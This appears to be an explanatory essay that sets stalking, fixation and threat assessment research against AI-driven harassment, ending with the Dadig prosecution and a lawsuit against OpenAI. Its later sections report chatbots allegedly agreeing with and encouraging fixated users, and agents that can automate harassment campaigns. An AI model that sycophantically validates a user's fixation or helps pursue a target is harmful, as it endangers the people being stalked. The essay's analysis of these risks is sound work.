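# Persistent AI-driven harassment in the light of threat assessment research on fixated individuals

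## What stalking, fixation and threat assessment are

Stalking is repeated unwanted contact or intrusion by one person that causes another fear or distress. Journalists first used the word for mentally ill fans who pursued celebrities, and California made stalking a crime in 1990, but the behaviour is older. English courts dealt with a persistent pursuer named Richard Dunn as early as 1840. Since the 1990s, psychiatrists and police have researched who stalks, why, and which cases end in violence. In nearly all of that research, stalkers wrote the letters, dialled the numbers and waited outside the house themselves. Chatbots and AI agents can now do some of this work. It is unclear which findings still hold if a campaign against one person no longer takes its author much time.

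A reasonable first guess is that findings about motive apply to AI-driven harassment better than findings about effort do. Software does not change what a man believes his former employer did to him. But an assessor who treats forty long letters as a sign of commitment is assuming that they took weeks to write, and software can now produce them much faster.

How much effort is saved depends on the software. A chatbot produces text only when somebody types to it. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) with access to tools and a memory, so it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. It can search for a name, publish a post about what it finds, check for replies the next day and answer them. The person who sets up and runs the agent is its operator. Older, scripted bots also ran unattended, but they followed rules that a programmer had written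 in advance, so they could send one message a thousand times but couldn't compose a new answer to whatever the target wrote back. A chatbot therefore saves its user the writing and a scripted bot saves the sending, while an agent can save both, along with some of the deciding about what to do next.

### What counts as stalking, and how many people it affects

To count stalking cases, police and researchers must decide how many incidents make behaviour "repeated", and their thresholds differ a good deal. Police in England and Wales record stalking after two or more occasions. In *Study of Stalkers* (1999), the clinical study on which much later work rests, Paul Mullen and colleagues required at least ten intrusions over at least four weeks. They judged whether contact was unwelcome by the victim's feelings, regardless of what the stalker claimed. Their threshold excluded brief nuisances, but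 it also assumed that a person carried out each intrusion. Ten intrusions used to take some determination, whereas an AI agent can send ten messages in a minute. A researcher could still learn much about the person behind the messages from the four-week condition, but little from the number of intrusions.

The victim's fear is harder to establish, and the British government plans to give it less weight. Prosecutors in England and Wales can struggle when a victim shows no fear or does not know about the stalking. In the Home Office's *Biggest shake-up of stalking laws in over a decade* (2026), ministers announced plans for a single offence based on the stalker's conduct, including a test of its likely effect on a reasonable person. They acted on a review by the barrister Richard Wright, who found that stalking is often too hard to distinguish from harassment, the wider term for repeated unwelcome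 conduct of any kind. Parliament has not yet passed the change. It could matter for campaigns that run mostly on web pages, because the target may not discover the pages for weeks.

The best figures on prevalence come from surveys of the public. In October 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that 3.9% of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, about 1.9 million, had experienced stalking in the year to March 2026. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) put the previous year's figure at 2.9%, or 1.4 million. The apparent rise of a third is somewhat doubtful, because ONS changed parts of its questionnaire at the start of the survey year and its October bulletin does not compare the two figures. In separate work on domestic abuse, ONS found a significant rise in stalking by partners and relatives. It judged that the overall increase in domestic abuse was partly real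 and that the new questions had probably affected its size.

The breakdown by sex is from an older year, the year to March 2024, when 4% of women and 2.3% of men were victims (ONS, 2024). In the same data, 20.2% of women and 8.7% of men had experienced stalking since age 16. The October bulletin gives no figure for how much of the stalking involved online contact. VISION's *Online and offline stalking victimisation in the Crime Survey* includes e-mail, the internet and location trackers under cyberstalking, and notes a shortage of studies that measure it over time. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics put the number of victims aged 16 and over at about 3.4 million for 2019, or 1.3%, but it used different questions, so the American and British rates are not directly comparable. None of these figures separates messages typed by a person from messages composed by software.

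### Fixation and grievance

Pathological fixation is an obsessive preoccupation with a person or a cause that damages the fixated person's own social or working life. Most people who pester somebody are not fixated on them. Intense interest is not enough to show fixation either, since a fan may cross a continent for concerts and still have a job and friends. A fixated person has usually lost things to the preoccupation, such as a job, savings, or friends who got tired of hearing about it. Clinicians also look for entitlement, such as believing that a singer owes them a reply rather than just hoping for one.

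A person can be fixated without being psychotic. Of the 145 stalkers whom Mullen and colleagues assessed, fewer than half (59) had a psychotic illness. The clinicians also found no clear line in practice between true delusions and the fanatical but not quite delusional ideas of people with personality disorders.

A grievance is a person's conviction that a particular person or institution has wronged them, combined with a wish to see the wrong put right or avenged. The wrong may be real, and often is at the start. Brooks and Barry-Walsh (2022), in *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence*, argue that the severity of the original event matters less than how the person experienced it. On their account, a grievance grows out of a threat to something the person needs: an identity, a place in a group, independence, or a sense of meaning. Once it has formed, the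 person gives weight to whatever supports the grievance and plays down or ignores whatever contradicts it, and over time their attitudes harden into fixed views of right and wrong.

Grievance and fixation often occur together, though either can exist alone. Someone in love with a newsreader may be fixated and feel no grievance, and most people with a grievance complain, lose, and get on with their lives. The overlap is high among people who have killed or tried to. Brooks and Barry-Walsh cite a study of active shooters in the United States in which 79% had acted on a grievance, and another of 377 perpetrators of mass or lone-actor violence in which 81% showed signs of pathological fixation. Both studies included only attackers, so these figures can't show how often aggrieved or fixated people become violent. Brooks and Barry-Walsh stress that many people hold grievances without ever becoming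 violent.

### Five motives, and the study behind them

Stalkers differ in what they want, and the most widely used way of sorting them starts there. Between 1993 and 1997 Mullen and colleagues collected cases at a forensic psychiatry clinic in the Australian state of Victoria. Courts, probation services, police and doctors had referred nearly all of the 145 people in the study; three had referred themselves. Four in five were men, the median age was 38, and more than half had never had a long-term relationship. The clinicians sorted them by motive and by the situation in which the stalking began:

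- Rejected stalkers (52 of the 145) react to the end of a close relationship, usually with a partner, and want reconciliation or revenge or both. A typical case would be a man who telephones his former wife every night, pleading on some nights and threatening on others.
- Intimacy-seeking stalkers (49) pursue someone they regard as their true love. A patient might send her doctor flowers each week in the certainty that he secretly loves her. Twenty-seven of the 49 believed that the other person returned their love.
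- Incompetent suitors (22) want a date or a sexual relationship and go about it badly. Think of a customer who keeps asking the same shop assistant out after she has refused. They know that she has no interest in them, and hope that persistence will change her mind.
- Resentful stalkers (16) set out to frighten and distress. One man in the study stalked a doctor who, he believed, had failed to diagnose his wife's cervical cancer.
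- Predatory stalkers (6) are preparing a sexual attack. One had equipped an isolated house for an abduction before he sought help.

Stalking Risk Profile's *Types of Stalking*, a guide for professionals who assess stalking cases, still uses these five types because what a stalker gains from the pursuit affects how others might stop it. It also describes a simpler scheme that sorts stalkers only by their prior relationship to the victim (former partner, acquaintance or stranger), which is useful because former partners are far more likely than other stalkers to be violent.

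Mullen and colleagues called their scheme of five types tentative. The groups overlap, and placing a person in one of them takes judgement. The sample also came from the severe end of stalking cases. The clinicians thought several thousand people in Victoria had probably been stalked during those years, while courts convicted 284 stalkers and the study covered 145. Type was also a weak guide to danger. Resentful and rejected stalkers made more threats than the rest, but once the researchers allowed for overlap between the factors, only previous convictions still predicted threats or assaults on the victim.

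The resentful group deserves particular caution because the original clinical picture of someone who hounds a single enemy is based on eight people. Grievance campaigns against a named critic, official or former colleague belong in this group, but only half of the 16 resentful stalkers were pursuing a vendetta against a specific person. The others felt wronged by the world in general and picked victims at random. One of them had just suffered a humiliating professional rejection and fixed on a young woman in the street because she looked attractive, wealthy and happy.

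Of the 145 stalkers in the study, 86% approached the victim in public places, 78% telephoned, 73% followed or watched the victim, and 65% wrote letters. Only two flooded anyone with e-mail. Almost all of them did this work without help, though three hired detective agencies, three talked acquaintances into joining in, and one chartered a helicopter. An AI agent is more like these helpers than like a better telephone, but it costs little and does not get bored or have second thoughts, as an acquaintance might. It cannot approach or follow a victim in person, so stalkers must still do that themselves.

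Another 12 of the stalkers started spurious legal actions. Some sued to force contact, and some accused their victims of stalking them. Clinicians have long known a related type, the querulant, who pursues a personal cause through endless complaints and lawsuits. The case often begins with a real wrong, such as a botched planning decision or an unfair dismissal. The querulant then sees each refusal as a further injustice and adds the clerk, the ombudsman and the judge to the list of wrongdoers. After some years the response is out of all proportion to the original wrong. Querulants are not necessarily deluded, and many never threaten anyone, but they write a great deal, and writing is the part of their activity that a language model makes easiest.

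The specialist teams that protect politicians, royalty and celebrities need more categories, because public figures attract people who have no personal history with them. Help-seekers write to a minister or a star as a last resort about a personal problem, such as an eviction, and tend to sound more helpless than angry. Attention-seekers use the target's fame to draw attention to themselves or a cause. In chaotic cases, psychosis is so severe that nobody can make out a motive. A palace may, for example, receive a parcel of several hundred pages that no reader can follow. Resentful stalkers make up much of the caseload. Rejected stalkers seldom reach these teams, because their pursuit begins in the target's private life.

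### Threat assessment and the arithmetic of rare events

Threat assessment means judging from behaviour whether a particular person is moving towards harming a particular target, and deciding how to intervene. It developed alongside an older practice, in which a clinician scores someone on risk factors (age, convictions, substance abuse) and uses the score to estimate the probability of violence. This kind of statistical prediction works tolerably well when the outcome is common but fails when it is rare, even if the test is good.

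Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every thousand people who send obsessive letters to officials will go on to attack, and that a test catches 90% of future attackers while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 letter-writers there are 10 future attackers, and the test finds 9 of them. It also flags 999 people who would never have attacked. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms are right. In general, if $p$ is the share of people who will attack, $s$ the share of attackers the test catches and $f$ the share of harmless people it flags, the proportion of correct alarms is

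$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

and when $p$ is tiny, the harmless people in the second term of the denominator swamp everything else.

The same test would work well where assault is more common. In the 1999 clinic sample, 52 of the 145 stalkers (36%) had assaulted their victims, mostly causing bruises and abrasions. At that base rate, about 83% of the alarms would be right. Assault is common among stalkers whom a court has sent to a forensic clinic, many of them former partners, but very rare among the much larger number of people who write furiously to strangers and institutions. AI is likely to multiply the output of this larger group. If more of them write, and write more, while the number of attackers stays the same, $p$ falls further and the number of false alarms grows.

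A conviction from ten years ago raises a person's long-run risk, but it cannot show whether anything is changing this week. Threat assessors therefore look for warning behaviours, meaning observable conduct that suggests a rising risk of targeted violence, and compare what the person says with what the person is in a position to do. Suppose two people write to the same scientist. One sends pages of abuse from another continent and has never travelled, while the other sends polite notes and has just rented a room in her street. A score based on angry language would wrongly rank the first as the greater risk. The shortage of attacks that makes the statistical tests unreliable also limits research, so researchers often study approaches, which are uninvited attempts to get physically near the target and are frequent enough to count. Approaches are an imperfect proxy for violence because many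 people who approach intend no harm.

Brooks and Barry-Walsh, one of whom works in a joint police and psychiatric unit of this kind in New Zealand, argue that such services can help without predicting who will attack. They can find distressed and disturbed people among whom attackers are more common than elsewhere, and help them with housing, treatment or other problems, which does them some good even if they would never have attacked anyone. This aim is more modest than prediction and easier to defend, although Brooks and Barry-Walsh concede that empirical research on the formal tools for assessing threat is still at a very early stage. It also depends on somebody noticing the right people, and until now those noticed have mostly been people who devoted many hours to their fixation.

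## How long stalking lasts, what sustains it and what it does to victims

Many stalking cases end within days, and most of the others last for months. Both findings rest largely on one survey in the Australian state of Victoria, which Purcell, Pathé and Mullen (2002) describe in *The prevalence and nature of stalking in the Australian community*. They posted a questionnaire to 3,700 adults chosen at random from one district's electoral roll. Without using the word "stalking", they asked about nine kinds of behaviour, such as following, unwanted telephone calls and interference with property. Of the 1,844 people who replied, 432 had experienced at least two intrusions that frightened them. The harassment had lasted from a day to 40 years. More than half of the cases had ended within a month, but a few very long ones raised the average to 7.8 months.

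In 2004 the same researchers proposed two weeks as the line between brief harassment and protracted stalking. *Association between stalking victimisation and psychiatric morbidity in a random community sample* (Purcell, Pathé and Mullen, 2005) reports that the harassment ended within two weeks for 196 of the 432 victims (45%), typically after two days. For the other 236, it lasted a median of six months. This is the source of the claim that nearly half of stalking cases end within two weeks, which clinicians repeat in the review *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* (2006).

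Putting the durations from the 2002 and 2005 papers together gives a rough idea of how quickly cases ended at each stage:

| Stage | Share of the 432 cases still going at its start | Share of those that ended during it |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 100% | 45% |
| Two weeks to one month | 55% | 17% |
| One to six months | 46% | 50% (about 13% a month) |
| Six to twelve months | 23% | 43% (about 9% a month) |

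About a quarter of the cases that continued past two weeks lasted a year or more. The longer a case had already run, the less likely it was to end in any given month.

The rate at which stalkers stop may fall over time partly because some grow more committed as they go on. But it would also fall if nobody's determination changed and some stalkers were more determined from the start, because the less determined would drop out early. In *Stalkers and Their Victims*, Mullen, Pathé and Purcell lean towards this second explanation and suggest that brief and extended stalking may be separate phenomena. Strangers or casual contacts usually carry out the brief kind, which consists mostly of approaches and following and comes from a clumsy attempt at courtship or anger over a slight. Former partners and acquaintances usually carry out the extended kind, which involves more messages, threats and violence.

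The forecast for a victim on the fifteenth day is the same on either account, but the implications for prevention differ. If commitment grows with time, stopping people early should prevent some of the long cases. If it doesn't, many early interventions will go to cases that were about to end anyway. Purcell and colleagues call for early intervention, but a survey about finished cases can't show which account is right.

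The threshold has weaknesses as a general rule. It comes from one district, and respondents with more than one harasser described the one they remembered best, which probably favoured longer cases. A study of 1,738 students and members of the public also casts some doubt on duration as a measure of seriousness. Three-quarters of participants admitted to some unwanted pursuit of former partners or people they wanted to go out with. Raising the minimum number of intrusions singled out people who reported more serious conduct, whereas raising the minimum duration made less difference. The number of intrusions may therefore be a better guide to intent than duration among people who make every call themselves.

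### Why samples give such different durations

The typical duration of stalking depends heavily on where researchers find victims. In the Australian survey, 13% of cases had lasted a year or more. In *Characteristics and Consequences of Intimate and Non-Intimate Partner Stalking in Lithuania*, Jarutienė, Laurinaitytė and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,517 adults, a sample intended to represent the country, and found 265 victims, 28% of whom had been stalked for more than a year. They defined stalking for respondents and asked about the most intense experience, which probably excluded trivial episodes.

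*The Impact of Stalking and Its Predictors* (Storey, Pina and Williams, 2023) examined the first 271 cases of 2018 in the records of the United Kingdom's National Stalking Helpline. It excluded four that did not meet the legal definition of stalking and nine in which the caller seemed to be suffering from delusions. About half of the remaining 258 cases had lasted more than a year. In *Characteristics of the stalking campaign*, men had been stalked for an average of 130 weeks before they went to the police and women for 79 weeks, although a few extreme cases can inflate such averages.

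Samples of victims who sought help overstate how long stalking typically lasts. Someone whose harassment stopped after two days has little reason to call a helpline, and someone stalked for three years has many more days on which to call than someone stalked for three weeks. These samples also understate how long their own cases will eventually last, because many victims call while the stalking is still going on. The samples are still useful, because the people in them are the ones services have to help.

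### What the stalker gets out of it

A person who pursues someone for months without getting what he asked for is presumably getting something else from the pursuit. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* describes what that might be for each of the five types of stalker.

For rejected stalkers, the pursuit becomes a substitute for the relationship that ended. A man who phones his former wife every night keeps some contact with her after the marriage is over. Intimacy seekers experience each intrusion as part of a shared relationship, often the only one in their lives. They believe that the other person loves them or soon will, so they need not see an unanswered letter as a failure.

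Incompetent suitors find little satisfaction in the pursuit itself and usually give up quickly, though they tend to start again with somebody else. Resentful stalkers enjoy a sense of power and control. Clinicians are normally reassured when a stalker can feel concern for the victim, but not when the stalker is resentful, because knowing that the victim is suffering encourages resentful stalkers to continue. Predatory stalkers find watching, planning and fantasising gratifying in themselves, and most keep out of sight to avoid alerting the victim.

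On this account, stalkers differ in how much response they need from the person they pursue. An intimacy seeker can find most of the reward without one, while a resentful stalker probably needs some sign that the attack has affected the victim, such as a changed telephone number or a public denial. However, the account comes from clinical experience with patients, and such rewards are easier to describe convincingly than to measure.

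Mullen, Pathé and Purcell describe a case that is hard to explain without some such reward. Their patient, whom they call Patrick, had agreed to move out for what he took to be a short break in his marriage. When his wife made the separation permanent, he telephoned her repeatedly, followed her and watched the house at night. He regarded this as a legitimate attempt at reconciliation and continued despite a court order and his bail conditions. He also lectured the magistrate, and later the parole board, on their moral failings, knowing that this would almost certainly keep him locked up. Over the next two years he went to prison several times and made two serious suicide attempts. His wife barricaded herself in her house and gave up a new relationship for fear of provoking him. She finally moved to another state under a different name, but Patrick still believed he had acted in the only way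 open to him.

A stalker's circumstances, as well as the reward, can sustain the stalking. Patrick and his wife had a child, and the 2006 review treats shared custody or a shared workplace as a hazard because it keeps bringing the two people together. Unemployment gives the stalker free time, and isolation leaves no friends or relatives who might tell them to stop. A fixated person has often lost both a job and friends to the preoccupation, so the damage from fixation can also help sustain it.

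### Who persists

The stalker's prior relationship with the victim is one of the more consistent predictors of how long stalking lasts. In the Australian survey, former partners persisted longest and strangers stopped soonest. Purcell and colleagues took this to mean that people persist more when they have invested more emotion in the victim. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* adds an exception, based on clinical impressions, for the small number of strangers who fixate on public figures.

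In a 2009 study of 200 stalkers, those who continued for longer were more likely to have had some prior acquaintance with the victim, to be over 30, to send unsolicited materials, to have an intimacy-seeking or resentful motive, and to be psychotic. Language models change the sending of materials more than they change the other factors.

Duration also varies widely among people who stalk former partners. Researchers in Brisbane surveyed 637 of them and grouped them by how long the stalking had lasted. Those who stopped after one to twelve months tended to feel hurt, worry about abandonment, think constantly about the other person and want the relationship back. Those who continued for more than a year were more likely to be over 30 and to have some higher education. They tended to avoid closeness in relationships, and they were angry. They were also less likely to have amorous motives and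 more likely to want to frighten or hurt the victim. Feeling suicidal or unable to cope was associated with both durations.

The Brisbane researchers suggest that the longest-lasting stalking may be the most malicious. That fits the data, but malice could also result from duration. A man who begins by pleading may be furious after fourteen months of refusals, and a questionnaire filled in afterwards will record the fury. Following the same people from the first weeks would show which came first.

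Sources disagree about how long resentful stalkers, who matter most in grievance campaigns, tend to persist. Drawing on clinical experience, *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* says that they rarely persist for long periods, and that stalkers who continue for many years are either seeking intimacy or unable to let go of a former partner. The 2009 study, however, found that a resentful motive was associated with longer persistence.

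Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group. A resentful stalker who keeps going for nine months has outlasted most incompetent suitors, but nine months is short compared with the fifteen years someone else has spent writing to the same actress. The small number of cases is also a problem, since only 16 of the 145 stalkers in Mullen's 1999 sample were resentful. If the proportion was similar in 2009, the finding rests on about 22 people.

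Even so, the association with longer persistence seems the safer one to plan around. The 2006 review itself reports high persistence in workplace stalking and in the stalking of professionals by former patients or clients, both settings where grievances are common. The Brisbane results also link hostility to the longest campaigns, though only among former partners. An assessor who expects a resentful stalker to lose interest soon is relying on clinical impression against two sets of data. Whether such campaigns would last even longer if they took less effort is a separate question.

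### Stopping and starting again

Some stalkers stop and later begin again, with the same victim or a new one. Estimates of how many do so range from about a quarter to a half:

- Rosenfeld (2003), in *Recidivism in stalking and obsessional harassment*, found that 49% of offenders reoffended, four-fifths of them within the first year.
- McEwan, Harder and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Stalking Recidivism in a Dutch Community Forensic Mental Health Sample*, studied 70 clinic clients. Over two years, police received new stalking reports about more than half of them, and 21% had stalked a new victim.
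- Coupland, Storey and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)*, traced 100 Canadian offenders for an average of 13.5 years. Police had investigated or charged 45 of them for stalking again, or courts had convicted them.
- *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking* (2023) cites a lower figure, 26.4%, for 241 people at a community clinic over an average of 212 weeks.

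The figures depend partly on what counts as starting again. Most researchers have counted only charges and convictions, while Coupland and colleagues also included police investigations, which pick up cases that ended in psychiatric treatment or a formal warning. The 13-year study had the longest follow-up but doesn't give the highest figure. If most people who resume do so within a year, as Rosenfeld found, extra years of follow-up add relatively few cases. All of these studies started with people whom the authorities had already caught or sent to a clinic, so their figures don't cover the many brief cases that are never recorded.

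The risk that a stalker will return to the same victim is different from the risk that they will pursue a new one. In an Australian study of 131 offenders, summarised by Coupland and colleagues, 17% returned to the original victim and 13% pursued someone else. According to the 2006 review, stalkers who are former partners are the most likely to return to the same victim, while those who stalk strangers are the most likely to choose a new one.

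Personality disorder was the strongest predictor of recurrence in Rosenfeld's study, especially when combined with substance abuse. He was surprised to find that people with delusional disorders were less likely to reoffend than others. This finding can be consistent with the 2009 link between psychosis and persistence. Untreated delusions may prolong a campaign, but once the police intervene, the most obviously ill stalkers are the most likely to receive treatment. The 2006 review offers treatment as a possible explanation for the lower reoffending rate, but has no conclusive evidence for it.

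Predicting which stalkers will resume is harder than estimating how many will. Coupland and colleagues found that a total score for the risk factors in each offender's file predicted new stalking, but the assessors' overall rating of low, moderate or high risk did not reliably predict it.

### What stalking does to the victim

Stalking disrupts victims' lives even though most are never assaulted. In the Australian survey, 18% reported an assault and 63% changed how they lived. Nearly a third altered their daily routine, and a similar share improved their home security. Some went out less (16%), changed their telephone number (14%) or moved house (7%). Fifteen per cent missed work, and victims lost an average of seven working days to appointments with police, courts or counsellors. Only 35% went to the police.

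Purcell and colleagues used the same survey to compare the victims' mental health with that of people who had never been harassed. They matched the two groups for sex, age, education and employment and gave everybody a 28-question screening test. Among victims of protracted stalking, 36.4% had symptoms at a level often found in people who seek psychiatric help. The rate was 21.9% after brief harassment and 19.3% in the comparison group, which was not a significant difference. Among people who had been stalked more than a year earlier, 34.1% still had symptoms above that level.

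Of the victims of protracted stalking, 11.9% said that the idea of taking their own life had recently kept coming into their minds, against 2.6% of the comparison group. Stalking may not account for the whole difference, because more of these victims had separated or divorced, which is distressing in itself, and the researchers could not match the groups for it. A survey taken at a single time also can't establish what the victims' health was like beforehand. But a general habit of complaining can't easily explain the contrast between brief and protracted cases, since the victims of brief harassment answered the same questions and their results were close to the comparison group's.

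Threats seemed to affect victims at least as much as physical assault did. Among victims of protracted stalking, Purcell and colleagues found marked post-traumatic symptoms in 27.2% of those who had been threatened and 9.0% of those who had not. The gap for physical assault was smaller (25.0% against 13.6%) and not significant at the strict threshold they had set. Several victims in an earlier clinical study thought they might have coped better with a physical assault than with the constant sense that something was about to happen. In Lithuania, however, violence did make a clear difference. The 21 victims of violent partners or former partners rated their fear at an average of 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3 for other victims. Even so, victims of non-violent partners rated their anxiety at 3.8.

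Researchers disagree about whether harm keeps growing with time. Storey and colleagues counted 48 kinds of harm in the helpline records, averaging about four per victim, and found no relationship between the number of harms and the length of the stalking. Other studies, including some that they review, found more harm in longer cases. The Australian and British results are compatible if harm differs mainly between stalking that ends within the first few weeks and stalking that continues. Nearly everybody who rings a helpline has already been stalked for longer than that, so comparing victims stalked for one year with victims stalked for three will not show the largest difference.

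The variety of a stalker's methods did predict harm in the helpline records. A stalker who sent e-mails, followed the victim, hacked an account and made threats did more kinds of damage than one who sent only e-mails, however many e-mails there were. But variety explained only 11% of the differences in total harm, and Purcell and colleagues had found almost no link between the number of methods and victims' symptoms. Variety may add more to victims' practical problems than to their distress. The helpline result may also reflect the length of the advisers' notes, which ran from half a page to a page and a half per case, since a longer note has room for more behaviours and more harms.

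The way researchers collect data on harms also affects how many they find. Helpline advisers recorded only what callers brought up, and suicidal thoughts appear in just 1.6% of the records. In an earlier study that Storey and colleagues cite, 24% of victims had considered or attempted suicide. Rates from spontaneous reports are therefore best read as minimums. Callers also mentioned effects that standard questionnaires leave out. In 35.3% of cases the stalking had affected other people, most often the victim's children. Isolation appeared in a fifth of the records, and one victim in eight had closed or disabled social media or e-mail accounts.

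Stalkers also turned institutions against their victims. One in five of the helpline cases involved vexatious complaints. Seven victims were investigated for stalking because their stalker had falsely accused them, and social services investigated another six cases after false reports. These numbers are small, but a stalker can do this kind of harm without visiting or threatening the victim, provided an official finds the complaint plausible enough to act on.

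### Stalking that stays online

There is little evidence on whether stalking that takes place entirely online is shorter or less harmful than stalking that combines messages with visits and following. Most surveys count each behaviour separately and don't report which victims experienced only the digital ones.

In 26 of the 258 helpline cases (10%), the stalker had done nothing beyond unwelcome communication. That category includes telephone calls, letters and gifts as well as e-mail and social media, so campaigns that used only messages were rare among people who sought help, at roughly 10% of cases at most. At least 60% of the cases combined communication with some form of contact, such as visiting or following, although Storey and colleagues also count hacking and electronic tracking as contact. Online-only cases may be common among people who never call a helpline.

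Some evidence suggests that stalkers keep up remote methods for longer than physical ones. In a survey of people's worst experiences, *Stalking and Intrusive Behaviors in Ghana* reports that calls, texts, gifts and letters continued for more than six months in 39.4% of cases, compared with 22.7% for e-mail and social media and 1.6% for damage to property. Effort and the risk of arrest could both explain the low figure for property damage, but neither explains why e-mail and social media came out below the mixed category of calls, texts, gifts and letters. The figures therefore don't support a simple rule that the easiest method lasts longest.

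Attacks on reputation are already common in stalking. In the Lithuanian survey, 29% of victims said the stalker had done things to harm their reputation, and 11% said the stalker had posted negative information about them. Stalkers who were not partners posted such material about twice as often as partners did (14% against 7%), but the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance.

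Fear in online cases also depends on what victims believe the stalker wants. Truss and de Roos (2024), in *Personality Attributions in the Context of Stalking of Ex-Intimates or Others*, describe Fissel's study of 576 cyberstalking victims. Victims were more fearful when they thought the motive was retaliation, revenge or rejection, and less fearful when they thought it was affection, even after Fissel controlled for the seriousness of the offence. In another study they review, the perceived motive most strongly related to harm was a desire for power and control. Both studies relied on victims' beliefs about the stalker's motive, which may often be wrong. Victims who cannot tell who is behind the messages, or whether a person wrote them at all, have even less to base those beliefs on.

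## How chatbots can strengthen a fixation on another person

A man who talks about his former girlfriend every evening for months will usually run out of listeners. Some friends tell him to let it go and others stop answering the phone, so he loses the people best placed to argue with him. He can have the same conversation with a chatbot at any hour, for as long as he likes. The chatbot has only his side of the story, and its answers will often agree with him. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people rate highly, and people tend to like being told they are right. AI researchers call the resulting tendency to agree sycophancy.

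Court records describe several people who stalked, threatened or killed someone after long conversations with a chatbot. The records show in some detail how a chatbot might strengthen a fixation, but they are much weaker evidence that chatbots did so in these cases.

### Three drivers of fixation

In *Cognitive-affective drivers of fixation in threat assessment* (2021), the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and the psychiatrist Tahir Rahman propose that pathological fixation has three possible drivers: delusion, obsession and extreme overvalued belief. Each can vary in intensity and calls for different management. They based this scheme on clinical observation and theory. They published it before ChatGPT existed, so applying it to chatbots is an inference.

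A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with complete conviction regardless of the evidence, and that the people around them do not share. For example, a woman may be certain that a newsreader signals his love for her through his choice of tie. Her sister probably can't argue her out of this belief, but she can refuse to go along with it, notice that the woman has stopped sleeping and get her to a doctor. An agreeable chatbot could instead accept the belief and help her work out what each tie means. The added detail matters because she may not act on a vague sense of being loved, but a theory that he is waiting at a particular studio on a particular night gives her a time and place to look for him.

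Psychiatrists have long known of shared delusions, in which a close companion adopts a patient's delusion. When the two separate, the companion often recovers, while the original patient usually still needs treatment. If a chatbot is comparable to the companion, taking it away from a deluded user removes some support for the belief but does not treat the illness.

An obsession, in the psychiatric sense, is an unwanted thought that keeps coming back although the person tries to resist it. A man may be unable to stop wondering whether his former wife was unfaithful, even though he knows the wondering is excessive. He asks his brother, who reassures him, and asks again the next day. Eventually the brother refuses to discuss it. Therapists give relatives roughly the same advice, because reassurance brings brief relief but strengthens the urge to ask again. A chatbot, however, will answer the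 same question two hundred times. Even a sensible answer, such as that nothing he has described suggests an affair, could keep him asking. When an obsession drives the fixation, a chatbot's constant availability may therefore do more harm than its agreement.

An extreme overvalued belief is shared by others in the person's culture or subculture. The person is not psychotic, but relishes the belief, defends it and grows more committed to it over time. Suppose a father believes, like many members of an online forum, that family courts conspire against men, and he fixates on the judge who heard his case. His friends argue with him or change the subject, and the forum's members have their own cases and lose interest in his judge. But a chatbot can produce new arguments about the judge every night, and they will probably be better written than his own.

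Clinicians already struggle to tell delusions from fanatical, overvalued beliefs. One way is to ask the patient whether anybody else holds the belief. Chatbots could make this harder, because a patient with a hundred pages of supportive ChatGPT replies may sincerely answer yes.

Friends do not always challenge a fixation either. A friend who hears only one side of a break-up often takes that side, and may even help with the stalking. But a friend may also have met the former partner, remembers how the person told the story last year, and has limited time to talk about it.

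### Brett Dadig: what he admitted and what prosecutors alleged

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, has admitted the stalking, but the chatbot's part in it is less certain. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026, according to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026). Between May and November 2025, he harassed 11 women from at least five states. He was attracted to many of them, and several worked at gyms. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, followed them, posted their pictures and locations online, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. Two of the women obtained protection orders, which he violated online and in person.

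In October 2026, the judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). Federal guidelines had suggested 41 to 51 months.

The claims about ChatGPT come from the indictment, and Dadig could plead guilty to stalking without admitting them. Prosecutors alleged that he treated the chatbot as his "therapist" and "best friend" and asked it about his future wife. TribLive, a local news outlet, reported that the chatbot said she would be fit and value her health, and might turn up in an athletic community or a gym. The indictment also describes replies that urged him to continue his podcast despite the "haters", according to Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*.

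The answer about Dadig's future wife would be harmless for almost anyone else. It reads like a horoscope and contains nothing that a filter for violent content would catch. But he was already calling women he met at gyms his future wives, and prosecutors said he took the chatbot's replies as encouragement. Much of that encouragement came from his own interpretation. Gyms banned him and women reported him to the police, but he moved on to other cities, and the alleged replies about "haters" would have given him a way to dismiss everyone who complained.

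Part of this account comes from Dadig himself. Ward reports in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that Dadig claimed the chatbot had encouraged him. Dadig has an obvious reason to say this, since he is explaining his own conduct.

Illness may also explain Dadig's behaviour. His lawyer told the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder and that hospitals in Florida had admitted him three times that autumn. The lawyer said Dadig was severely depressed for much of 2024 and became manic in 2025, when he spent too much, travelled compulsively and had grandiose ideas. Mania could explain the travel, the confidence and perhaps the long conversations with ChatGPT. The lawyer has an interest in emphasising illness, but three hospital admissions are hard to dismiss.

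### Jane Doe v. OpenAI

The most detailed account of a chatbot's role in stalking is still an allegation. On 9 April 2026 a San Francisco woman, called Jane Doe in court papers, sued OpenAI over her former boyfriend's use of its chatbot, ChatGPT. Her lawyers at Edelson PC wrote the *Complaint* (2026) without access to his ChatGPT conversations. They relied on documents he had sent her, his descriptions of the chats, e-mails to OpenAI on which he had copied her, and the changes she saw in him.

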